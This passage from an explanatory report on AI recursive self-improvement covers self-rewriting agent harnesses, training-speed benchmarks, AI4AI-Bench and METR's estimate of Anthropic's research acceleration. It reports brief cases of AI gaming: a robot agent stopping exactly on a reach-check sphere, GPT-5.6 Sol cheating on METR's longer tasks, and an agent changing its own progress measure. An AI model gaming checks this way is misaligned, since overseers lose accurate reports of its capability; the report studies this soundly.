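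*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) calls recursion "structural" when a revised system controls a later round of improvement, and "effective" when it then produces better successors on a comparable budget. Three runs of the ignition test had structural recursion, but nobody knows yet whether it was effective.

More runs would help, but they are expensive because each step of the outer loop requires running a complete agent on every task several times, and halving the uncertainty takes four times as many runs. The noise also builds up, because an agent's search goes differently each time, the score of what it finds is uncertain, and the outer loop keeps whichever agent has the highest grade. An agent that gets the highest grade by luck becomes the basis for later rewrites, and a rewrite that is better may fail to beat its inflated grade.

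Such luck is common in other projects too. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe one called Athanor, in which researchers re-evaluated 23 of the best candidates. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones.

### Has anyone passed a stricter version?

Chen, Zhu and Zheng looked for comparisons like the ignition test in 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claim to have produced a better improver and 23 report some related comparison, nearly always with a favourable result. Only four of the 26 gave an earlier and a later improver the same starting point and budget.

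In STOP, one of the four, the improved improver was better with GPT-4 but not with the weaker models. In MASS, a later-generation model was better at optimising workflows than its predecessor. However, one model acted as agent, evaluator and optimiser, and although AI judges reported gains, results were flat on two benchmarks that ran actual tests. A third project, Sivia, found that a learned updater revised the same stored skill better than the initial updater did.

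*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest positive result. Its system can change its own training data, harness and weights, and a further layer rewrites the rules for proposing and scheduling those changes. The target model plays every AI role in the loop, so it gets no help from a stronger model. As Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe the test, the researchers made two copies of one system and improved one with the original improver and the other with the updated one. On the same budget, the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2.

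That is nearly 50% more, which is direct evidence that an improver can get better at improving. But it is a single comparison from one starting system, on coding and science questions with known answers. For the gains to compound, each new improver would have to produce a still better one, with the advantage growing each time. Showing that would take a series of these tests.

*Hyperagents* reports a larger effect under a looser test. Its agents can rewrite the part of themselves that does the rewriting, which the Darwin Gödel Machine did not keep separate. According to *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), when the researchers moved evolved agents to the task of grading olympiad mathematics and froze the rewriting part, the agents still improved by 0.630, while the initial agent did not improve. But the evolved agents also brought their problem-solving part with them,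 so some of the difference may come from their different starting point.

### Who decides what counts as better?

People made the important choices in AIDE² before the run began. They picked the tasks, the models, the budget and the rule for accepting a rewrite, and the outer loop could not change any of them. The loop worked well partly because the tasks were varied enough to reward general improvements over tricks.

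A robotics project in the survey by Chen, Zhu and Zheng had a worse measure of success. Its loop accepted a change to the robot's skills only after replays, paired trials in fresh scenes and a test on a held-out task. Changes kept passing over 123 rounds, but the robot never completed the task it was meant to learn. The check for reaching an object accepted any position within a sphere around it, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface. The researchers also had to repair the harness by hand about twice for every change the loop accepted.

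Even a sound benchmark can overstate progress. The Mendel Gödel Machine, another descendant of the Darwin Gödel Machine, raised its accuracy on the 60 tasks used for selection from 50.8% to 93.2%. The same harness gained 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other coding benchmarks. Those gains are useful, but each is less than a third of the 42.4-point gain on the selection tasks.

### How much can a harness do without a better model?

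A change to an agent's harness takes effect at once, and an engineer can read and undo it. A change to the model's weights takes computing power and is very hard to inspect, but it can give the model abilities that no arrangement of prompts and tools would bring out. If there is a limit to how much a better harness can improve an agent, a loop that rewrites only the harness will stop improving the agent once it reaches that limit.

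Srikanth and colleagues tested their harness with stronger models, allowing $20 per run. On ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash with the final harness scored 1858, beating Claude Fable 5, a much more expensive model, which scored 1796 with the starting harness. On MLE-Bench, Fable 5 got no measurable benefit from the final harness, as one would expect if a strong model already does unaided what the harness helped a weaker one do.

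The Darwin Gödel Machine, however, suggests that a better model does not always need its harness less. The system evolved its harness with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Zhang and colleagues tested the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 19.0% with the original harness and 59.5% with the evolved one, a bigger gain than the older model's. A better model may be able to use a good harness more fully, although the 19.0% score also suggests that the original harness suited the newer model badly.

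A simple alternative to changing the harness is to spend more computing power on each task. *Dalek* (2026) cites an experiment that compared the two with equal feedback and equal budgets. Automatic harness evolution did not consistently do better, and its gains carried over poorly to new tasks. AIDE²'s gains carried over better, but the experiment is still a good reason to compare any self-improving agent with what the same budget would achieve without self-improvement.

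Changing the weights does not by itself make a loop recursive. In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attack a model with prompts designed to get harmful answers, train it on the attacks that worked, and repeat with the updated model. Across four models, the success rate of a kind of attack not used in training fell from 86% to 31% on average. The procedure that searches for a good training recipe never changes, and Zheng and colleagues say they use "recursive" in a bounded sense.

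*RSI-Env* (2026) describes an agent that changed both its harness and its weights. It began with 82.0% on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, and rewrote its harness to reach 85.0%. The updated agent then wrote 48 training examples and used them to train new weights, which raised the score to 88.0%. An improved system did carry out the next improvement, but to know whether the better harness helped, we would need to have the original agent write 48 examples too and compare the results.

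Other experiments in *RSI-Env* had outside models do the improving, and stronger models did not consistently produce better systems. Gains on the target benchmark sometimes came with losses elsewhere. A more capable model may usually be a better improver, but these results are a reason to test that each time.

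## Can agents improve the way models are trained?

Improving a harness doesn't change the model inside it. To build better models, agents have to improve the training process, and some of that work is much harder than the rest. The easiest part is making existing training code run faster without changing what it computes. Running experiments towards a target set by someone else is harder, and changing how a model learns seems to be hardest.

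### Making the same code run faster

Speed improvements are easy to score by checking that the output stays the same and timing the program. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. Google used it on a kernel that multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. The kernel splits each multiplication into blocks, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing them. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

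The second number is so much smaller because the kernel is only one part of the training program. If a part takes up a share $f$ of the running time and becomes $s$ times as fast, the program saves

$$f\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

of its time. With $s = 1.23$ and a saving of 1%, $f$ comes to about 5%, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%. Still, 1% of a run that size is a lot of computing, and Gemini models had helped to make the training of Gemini models cheaper. DeepMind called the gains moderate and said that feeding them into the next version of AlphaEvolve took months.

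Anthropic gives every new model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52x in April 2026. Data Science Dojo reports a speedup of 69.61x for the later Claude Mythos 5 on what appears to be the same test. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

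If the original code takes an hour to run, a 4x speedup cuts that to 15 minutes, 52x to 69 seconds and 69.61x to 52 seconds. A 52x speedup is possible only if 98% of the running time was avoidable. Engineers have spent years tuning the code that trains a company's main models, so it is very unlikely to contain that much waste. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and warns against reading it as a speedup of real training.

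Comparing models with each other on the same code is more informative than comparing them with people. The models went from 3x to 52x in eleven months, which is a big change. The estimate for people covers only how long a person needs to reach 4x, not how far that person would get in a week.

OpenAI has a similar test called NanoGPT, with very different results. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the agent gets one GPU and has to cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set quality. Its score is the share of the original time that it saves:

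$$\text{score} = \frac{t_{\text{baseline}} - t_{\text{trial}}}{t_{\text{baseline}}}$$

A 52x speedup would score 98% on this scale. The best human solution scores 72.38%, a speedup of about 3.6x. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports a score of 9.69%, or about 1.1x, for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model in July 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scores higher than Sol. But OpenAI notes that the test involves only a small training set-up and does not show that a model could design or operate a full-scale run.

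So current models can look far better than people on one speed test and far worse on another. The difference in starting code is probably one reason. Another is that OpenAI's test counts only time and final quality, so contestants can also change how the model learns. Anthropic's correctness checks leave less room for such changes.

### Running a research project

In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The floor for the score was the weak supervisor's own performance. The ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The measure was how much of the gap between them a method recovered:

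$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

With a floor of 60% and a ceiling of 80%, for example, a method that scored 70% would have recovered half the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents recovered 97%. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost roughly $18,000 in computing, or about $22.50 an hour. Two people working an ordinary week would put in about 80 hours, so the agents had perhaps ten times as much working time. That makes the result less impressive as a comparison of skill. The difference in working time matters less to a company, which can run many agents at once but can't easily hire ten times as many researchers.

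The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with other agents working in parallel. People chose the problem and decided how to score it. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which is a serious limitation if such agents are to build a successor. But human ideas often fail at larger scale too, so the poor transfer doesn't by itself show that the agents were worse researchers than people.

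Agents are also getting better at the troubleshooting that takes up much of a research project. OpenAI tests its models on 41 real bugs from its own experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to resolve. GPT-5.5 scored 50%, GPT-5.6 Sol 68.3% and GPT-6 Astra 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs. In six of the tasks, the model has to rediscover misbehaviour or faulty training environments without any hint of what to look for.

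The Decoder reports that Sol also carried out post-training, the later stage of training, on Luna, a smaller model in the same family. The prompt was fairly loose, and the OpenAI researcher Kathy Shi said that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work. But the instructions covered the training configurations, the choice of GPUs, the launch scripts and the checks on the run. Sol therefore seems to have mostly followed an established procedure, which is useful to OpenAI but isn't evidence that Sol could have invented the procedure.

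A-Evo Lab makes a stronger claim about its own autonomous post-training run, which involved a much larger model than the GPT-2-sized ones in earlier public demonstrations. The lab says the system detected that its measure of progress had become misleading and changed what counted as evidence. A good researcher would do the same, but an agent that can change its own measure can also choose one that makes its results look better, so a result like this needs a held-out evaluation.

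### Changing how a model learns

*AI4AI-Bench*, from August 2026, tests agents on the hardest kind of improvement, finding better learning algorithms, and argues that recursive self-improvement depends on it. The chip limits how fast code can run, and the supply of human text for training is finite. A better learning algorithm gets more capability out of the same computing power, and every later training run benefits, including the one that produces the next agent. For example, researchers had to invent the learning algorithm GRPO only once to be able to use it in later training runs.

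The benchmark consists of ten research repositories, frozen so that every agent starts from the same code. Eight of them train models, each with a different kind of algorithm. For example, one fine-tunes a coding model on worked examples, another uses reinforcement learning to train a model to play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and a third trains an image generator to make more attractive pictures. The remaining two do no training in their original form. One averages the weights of 72 existing models, and the other deletes about 70% of a language model's weights while trying to keep it working.

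Each attempt goes through these steps.

1. The agent gets a repository, a starting model and four hours on one B300, a powerful Nvidia GPU. It can change the training code however it likes, run its own experiments and check a quick, cheap measure of progress as often as it wants.
2. After four hours the agent stops. Only its code goes forward, without any weights it trained or notes it made.
3. The code runs from scratch for up to twelve hours. For the tasks that involve training, the evaluator scores the last three saved versions of the model and counts the best.
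4. The evaluator uses a measure that the agent could not run during its four hours. The repository's original code goes through the same procedure for comparison.

Since the tasks have different measures, such as puzzles solved or perplexity, the researchers convert every result to one scale. A model that has learned nothing scores 0, the original algorithm scores 0.1 and the optimum scores 1. For results that beat the original, the formula is

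$$\sigma = 0.1 + 0.9\,\frac{\varphi(x)-\varphi(x_b)}{\varphi(x^*)-\varphi(x_b)}$$

where $x$ is the new result, $x_b$ is the original algorithm's result, $x^*$ is the optimum, and $\varphi$ puts the measure on a suitable scale. For perplexity, $\varphi$ is the negative logarithm. In the weight-deleting task, for instance, cutting perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2 closes 30% of the distance to the optimum of 1, because the logarithm falls from 3.98 to 2.79. The score is therefore $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.30 = 0.37$.

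The researchers tested six models at various levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks as it works, for a total of 29 configurations and 290 attempts. The mean score was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 did best with an average of 0.250, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 0.191. In 124 attempts (43%), the agent scored below the original algorithm or produced no usable model.

These averages hide large differences between tasks:

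| Task | Original algorithm | Best of 29 configurations | Optimum on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a coding model (problems solved) | 12.7% | 13.8% | 100% |
| Training a small model on a larger one's guidance (competition maths solved) | 43.6% | 44.9% | 100% |
| Generating molecules (prediction error, lower is better) | 65.8 | 63.7 | 0 |
| Training on preferences (instructions followed) | 42.4% | 62.2% | 100% |
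| Deleting weights (perplexity, lower is better) | 53.4 | 13.0 | 1 |
| Playing Sokoban (puzzles solved) | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |

The averages are low partly because the top of the scale is a theoretical limit that no algorithm could reach on most of these tasks. A perplexity of 1 would require a model to predict every word of a text with certainty, and a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters will not solve every problem in a hard benchmark. There is also no human score, so an average of 0.166 does not show how the agents compare with researchers given the same four hours.

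The results relative to the original algorithms are easier to interpret, and they are not very encouraging. On the fine-tuning task, only two of the 29 configurations scored above the original recipe, one of them only slightly, and the best of 29 results will partly reflect luck. Sokoban raises the averages a great deal. Without it, the overall mean falls to about 0.146 and Opus 5's average to about 0.205.

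### Why most agents left the learning alone

The researchers had a language model classify 280 of the agents' submissions by what they changed. It found no classifiable change in 17. Of the other 263, 141 changed only settings of the training run, such as its length, the learning rate or which saved version of the model to keep. The remaining 122 changed how the model learns, by altering the error that training tries to reduce, the rule for updating the weights, the data, or the kind of feedback the model gets.

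Submissions that changed the learning scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Sokoban accounts for part of the difference, but without it the averages are still 0.182 and 0.128. Stronger models also changed the learning more often, so the difference may partly reflect their skill rather than the value of the change. However, submissions that changed the learning also scored higher on average within four of the five models whose submissions the researchers classified.

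The agents changed how the model learns in 8% of submissions at the lowest reasoning effort and 64% at the highest. The mean score rose from 0.094 to 0.196 between those settings. Only the GPT-5.6 models had the lowest setting, but their scores alone rose by a similar amount, from 0.094 to 0.204. About half of that rise comes from Sokoban, since the mean score on the other nine tasks rose from 0.097 to 0.153.

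*AI4AI-Bench* concludes that more reasoning mainly gives agents the "nerve" to attempt the changes that improve results. That may be right, but agents at higher reasoning settings also did more work. Among the GPT-5.6 models, the typical number of tests an agent ran in its four hours rose from 4 to 16, and the number of lines it edited rose from 18 to 246. Fewer attempts also ended without a usable model. More reasoning did not always help. Opus 5 did best at its medium setting, with a score of 0.288, and scored only 0.190 at its second-highest setting.

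In the most successful submissions, the agents did change how the model learns. The original Sokoban code uses GRPO. The agents that reached 100% instead generated large numbers of puzzles, labelled each position with the best move, and trained the model to imitate those moves. This was a clever choice, but it depends on having a program that can solve Sokoban, and no program can label each step of an AI research project with the best next move.

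In the weight-deleting task, the original method removes weights once and stops. One agent added two stages of training in which the reduced model learned to imitate the full one, and perplexity fell from 53.4 to about 13. The rules allowed this, but the submission used computing power for training and the original method used none. The agent also diagnosed a bug in its first attempt, tracing a perplexity of 572 to a step that overwrote the input to the network's first layer.

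On the weight-averaging task, another agent first built a faster way to test its ideas, cutting each test from about 190 seconds to 0.38. It then compared five methods and recorded two further approaches that had failed. Most of the agents didn't show such good research habits. But the methods were familiar, and the paper concludes that today's agents "recover a competent default rather than design past one".

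### OpenAI's index

OpenAI combines several tests of AI research work into what it calls the RSI Index. Its launch page for GPT-5.6 gives these scores:

| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and fix bugs in OpenAI's experiments | 50% | 68.3% |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast kernels for OpenAI's own hardware | 29.3% | 61.1% |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model in less time | 2.65% | 9.69% |
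| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a raw model on a chosen benchmark within five hours | 38.8% | 50.3% |
| RSI Index | A combination of tests | 41.7% | 57.9% |

Sol improved on every test, but its index of 57.9% is hard to interpret. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese introduction to the subject, points out that OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks, their weights or the formula. The unweighted average of Sol's four scores is 47.3%, so the index must use unequal weights or include other tests. The index is not a pass rate, and it does not measure how far OpenAI has got towards recursive self-improvement.

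The individual scores are more useful because OpenAI explains some of them. In PostTrainBench Lite, 0% means no improvement on the raw model and 100% means matching the version that its developers had trained to follow instructions. Sol scores about 50%, with one GPU and internet access. *AI4AI-Bench* notes that agents make much of their progress on the full version of this test by choosing good data and a good starting point, so an agent can score well without finding a better learning algorithm. A generally stronger model is evidently not always better at this work, since the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra scored slightly higher than Sol on PostTrainBench Lite and clearly higher on NanoGPT, at 14.5%.

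OpenAI's own thresholds suggest that these abilities are still limited. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) places all three GPT-5.6 models below "High" capability in AI self-improvement, and Astra's debugging score was below OpenAI's indicative threshold for that level. METR (2026) judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development. METR based this judgement on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, because Sol had cheated on so many of the longer tasks in METR's own evaluation that the resulting measurement was unreliable.

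The self-improvement section of Astra's system card discusses the tests one by one and gives no value for the index. It also adds a fifth test, built from machine learning competitions. OpenAI has good reason to improve its tests, but an index with an unpublished formula and a changing set of tasks is not much use for tracking progress over several generations of models.

### Training a model for the job

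General-purpose models may do poorly at AI research partly because their developers trained them for other things. *Frontis-MA1* describes a 35-billion-parameter model trained specifically for machine learning engineering. It learned to draft, improve and debug programs, and to combine two programs. At test time, a search harness applies these operations repeatedly to build better solutions.

The model first learned from 26,259 examples of successful work by stronger models, and then from reinforcement learning on its own attempts. Since the search keeps only the best program it finds, the developers replaced GRPO's usual way of comparing attempts with one that favours the top of the group:

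$$A_i \approx \frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} e^{\beta r_j}} - 1$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $G$ is the number of attempts and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours the best. If four programs earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and $\beta$ is 5, GRPO would reinforce the last two, with advantages of about +0.29 and +1.45. The new formula gives the third program about −0.40 and the fourth about +7.9, so training pushes the model towards the best program and away from the second best.

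The specialised training raised the model's medal rate on 22 machine learning competitions from 39.39% to 60.61%, or from about 9 medals to 13. The model used the same harness before and after the training, with 12 hours per task on a consumer graphics card. An enhanced harness raised the rate to 71.21%, ahead of GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness and close to the much larger Kimi K3. The model also improved on NatureBench Lite, a benchmark kept out of the training, where it matched the best known result on 70% of tasks, up from 50%.

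A company can therefore train a model to get better at improving machine learning programs, which was never done in neural architecture search. But people designed the training method, and stronger models supplied the first examples. Classification and regression, which are conventional prediction problems, made up 87% of the training tasks. Doing well on these tasks does not require designing a new way to train a language model, so the results do not show that Frontis-MA1 could produce a better successor.

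### Where the gains would compound

A 52x speedup, a recovered gap of 97% and a benchmark score of 0.166 can't be compared on a common scale, but the agents' advantage over existing human work clearly shrinks as the task moves from running code faster to changing how a model learns. Cunningham and colleagues' point about checking probably explains part of this, since a speedup takes far fewer resources to verify than a new learning algorithm. Also, when the task is to speed up a fixed program, a person has already made more of the decisions.

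This pattern is awkward for the argument about recursive self-improvement, because agents are strongest at the kind of work whose gains run out soonest. Better learning algorithms could keep improving each new generation of models, but in that area agents have mostly produced methods that people already knew.

The pattern may not last. Results on Anthropic's speed test went from modest to very strong in under a year, and *AI4AI-Bench* tested models that OpenAI's Astra has since surpassed. The effect of reasoning effort also leaves it unclear how much of the weakness comes from a lack of ability and how much from a habit of making safe changes. Researchers could test this by requiring randomly chosen agents to change the learning algorithm. If those agents did as well as the ones that chose to change it, better instructions alone would improve the results. If they did worse, the agents that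 left the algorithm unchanged may have been right to do so.

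## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

The experiments described so far gave agents tasks that researchers had set up in advance, but AI companies also use agents in their everyday work. If the argument for recursive self-improvement is right, those companies should now be improving their models faster than before. Uplift is how many times more a person or team gets done with AI than without it. Staff can have a large uplift while the models improve only a little faster.

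### Eight times as much code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic. That share doesn't measure speed, because it would be just as high if Claude had taken over the typing without increasing the engineers' output.

The volume of code is a somewhat better guide. According to Anthropic, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, notes that the multiple was 2.5 at the end of 2025 and 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026, so most of the rise happened within about six months.

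Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. AI often uses more lines for the same job. In a 2025 METR trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per task when they could use AI. People also ask agents for code they would not have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include making a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other and redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check.

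Coding is also only part of research. Kwa estimates the uplift from a standard economic model in which a researcher's output depends on both code and everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting results:

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

Here $U$ is the researcher's uplift, $M$ is the increase in code and $\beta$ is the share of working time spent on coding before AI. If $M$ is 8 and $\beta$ is one half, the uplift is $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$.

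Kwa finds that this answer hardly depends on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. If extra code is a poor substitute, researchers would spend less time coding and put the time they saved into other work. AI would then have to make coding about 23 times as fast to produce eight times the code, and the researchers' uplift would be about 2.75. If code is a very good substitute, they would code nearly all day, so making coding 4.2 times as fast would be enough, and their uplift would be about 3.1.

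Other assumptions affect the estimate more. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI-written code is also 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, which is roughly the middle of the range from the trial, it falls to about 2. Kwa settles on about 2.5 for coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree. The model assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way most helps their research, but Kwa concedes that some may write more code because doing it with agents is fun.

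### What people report, and what a trial found

In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that AI had raised their output about fourfold. By October, staff voting with emoji in informal Slack polls estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model sped up their own work about 12x (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

METR has good reason to distrust developers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up. In a trial in early 2025, it randomly chose which tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI for. The developers thought AI made them about 20% faster, but they were about 20% slower with it. A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 72 minutes with it, while the developers' estimate implies about 50.

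The slowdown is out of date, since those developers used much weaker models and some had little experience with them. But it is still relevant that they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.4. If Anthropic's staff made the same proportional error, a reported 4x speedup would really be about 2.8x, close to Kwa's figure. The error may not have stayed the same, however, and could easily be larger when people estimate how long they would have needed for work they no longer do by hand.

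METR began a new trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they did not trust its results. Many more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. AI probably helps these developers most, so their absence makes the measured speedup too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered. And when a developer runs several agents at once, it is hard to measure how long each task took.

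So the most rigorous way to measure uplift has become hard to use, but surveys are easier to run. METR (2026) asked engineers and researchers how much AI had increased the speed and the value of their work. The median answer was 3x for speed but only 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on how METR asked the question. Someone who makes a chart in ten minutes instead of a day is working much faster, but the gain in value may be small if the chart wasn't worth a day's work.

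The respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The increase is plausible, but METR's trial measured a slowdown over a period that included March 2025. The two studies involved different people, so both results could be right, but the overlap in time is another reason to treat the exact multiples cautiously.

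Surveys can also mislead in the other direction. Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found that the survey gave little evidence for this, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

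OpenAI has described its research mostly in terms of the work AI now does. One of its employees said in September that it has largely automated the training of experimental models. If so, the way OpenAI works has changed considerably, but we can't infer from that how much faster its models are improving.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Measuring the pace of progress directly requires comparing successive models, including unreleased ones. METR did this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with a small team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and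 the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

METR alone controlled the methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could turn down requests for data and redact what METR published. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. Unreleased models were dated by the day most Anthropic employees gained access to them, which put them on the same timeline as the released ones.

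METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But as Brinsa points out, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index.

Those assumptions matter because a combined score has no natural unit. Ten points near the top of the index may represent more or less progress than ten points lower down, depending on how hard the tasks at each level are assumed to be. When METR varied this and other choices, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

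The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two possible reasons. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This conclusion rests partly on evidence that outsiders cannot see, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster.

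The published benchmark analysis makes some acceleration likely, but the case for a figure as high as two depends considerably on METR's judgement of the redacted evidence, so readers have to decide how far to trust METR. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Anthropic might therefore have wanted investors to think it was speeding up. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's researchers had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they were not setting out to confirm a belief they already held.

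### Why researchers speed up more than progress does

If Anthropic's staff really worked 12 times as fast, why would its models improve only twice as fast? Part of the answer is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and AI assistance does not supply more of it. Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{research speedup} = (\text{labour uplift})^{0.55} \times (\text{growth in compute})^{0.45}$$

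With the same compute, doubling the work that researchers can do makes research only about 1.5 times as fast. Multiplying their work by 2.8 makes it about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace requires multiplying their work by about 3.5. This could reconcile Kwa's estimate with Anthropic's statement, in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's overall progress.

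That statement is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's own survey. The formula converts a fourfold uplift into a research speedup of about 2.1, so unless the formula is badly wrong, either the staff overestimated their uplift or Anthropic underestimated its progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests the survey mostly captures "vibes". It also urges Anthropic to publish the reasoning that connects survey answers to overall progress, or to let outsiders review it privately.

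Faster research also affects only part of what makes new models better. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's capability as the product of better methods and the computing power used to train it. If each originally contributed half of yearly progress, and training runs keep growing at the old rate, methods have to contribute three times as much as before to double yearly progress. If methods originally contributed two thirds, they have to contribute 2.5 times as much.

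Cotra allows for a speed-up of 2 to 3 times. Assuming, for simplicity, that labour and experimental compute (computing power for trial runs) matter equally in finding better methods, the labour uplift has to be the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra's best guess for the uplift needed today is about 10 times, because the accelerated research has already made some of the easier discoveries.

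Cotra notes that this is close to the 12x in the Slack polls. The agreement adds only a little support, because METR considers the polls very loose evidence and Cotra says that a figure substantially above or below 10 is plausible. A poll about personal speed can also mislead if the work people now do quickly wasn't what was delaying the next model.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

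METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, though it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

Interviewees gave more than one explanation for the speedup. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more ideas. Coding agents could plausibly lead to better models this way. Another employee thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

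Progress can also speed up because researchers find a more productive method. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of AI capability it examined, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Such a change would help a company even if AI agents had written none of its code. But reasoning models first appeared in 2024, so METR's baseline already includes part of their effect, and they cannot easily explain the whole difference between the two periods.

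Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that if AI lets researchers produce more ideas, a company has a strong reason to buy more experimental compute to test them. METR's point about training compute does not address this objection. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and experimental compute doubles research speed, while doubling it through labour alone would require a labour uplift of 3.5. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for the extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

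The objection is strong as a point about what AI labour could do by itself with a fixed supply of chips, but weaker as an account of what caused the acceleration. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made compute more useful, the resulting progress would not have happened without AI either. How much the objection lowers the 80% depends on how much experimental compute Anthropic added.

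### Are there more discoveries?

Outsiders can't see most of METR's evidence, so public signs of faster research are useful. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush plotted all the public records they could find of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, and looked for changes in the slope. By August 2026, people were finding security vulnerabilities much faster than before. Discoveries in mathematics had sped up somewhat, though these are harder to count. Optimisations, such as faster algorithms, had not sped up dramatically.

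Optimisation is the closest of these fields to AI development, so its result doesn't fit well with a doubled pace at Anthropic. But companies have good reason to keep their best training methods secret, and METR thinks it quite plausible that they are making discoveries they don't disclose. The records also stop in August, which is a long time ago in this field, and the mathematical ones in particular probably understate the current pace. Still, the comparison suggests that AI speeds up discovery unevenly, so a doubling on well-specified tasks at one company may not apply to research in general.

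### Had Anthropic passed its own warning threshold?

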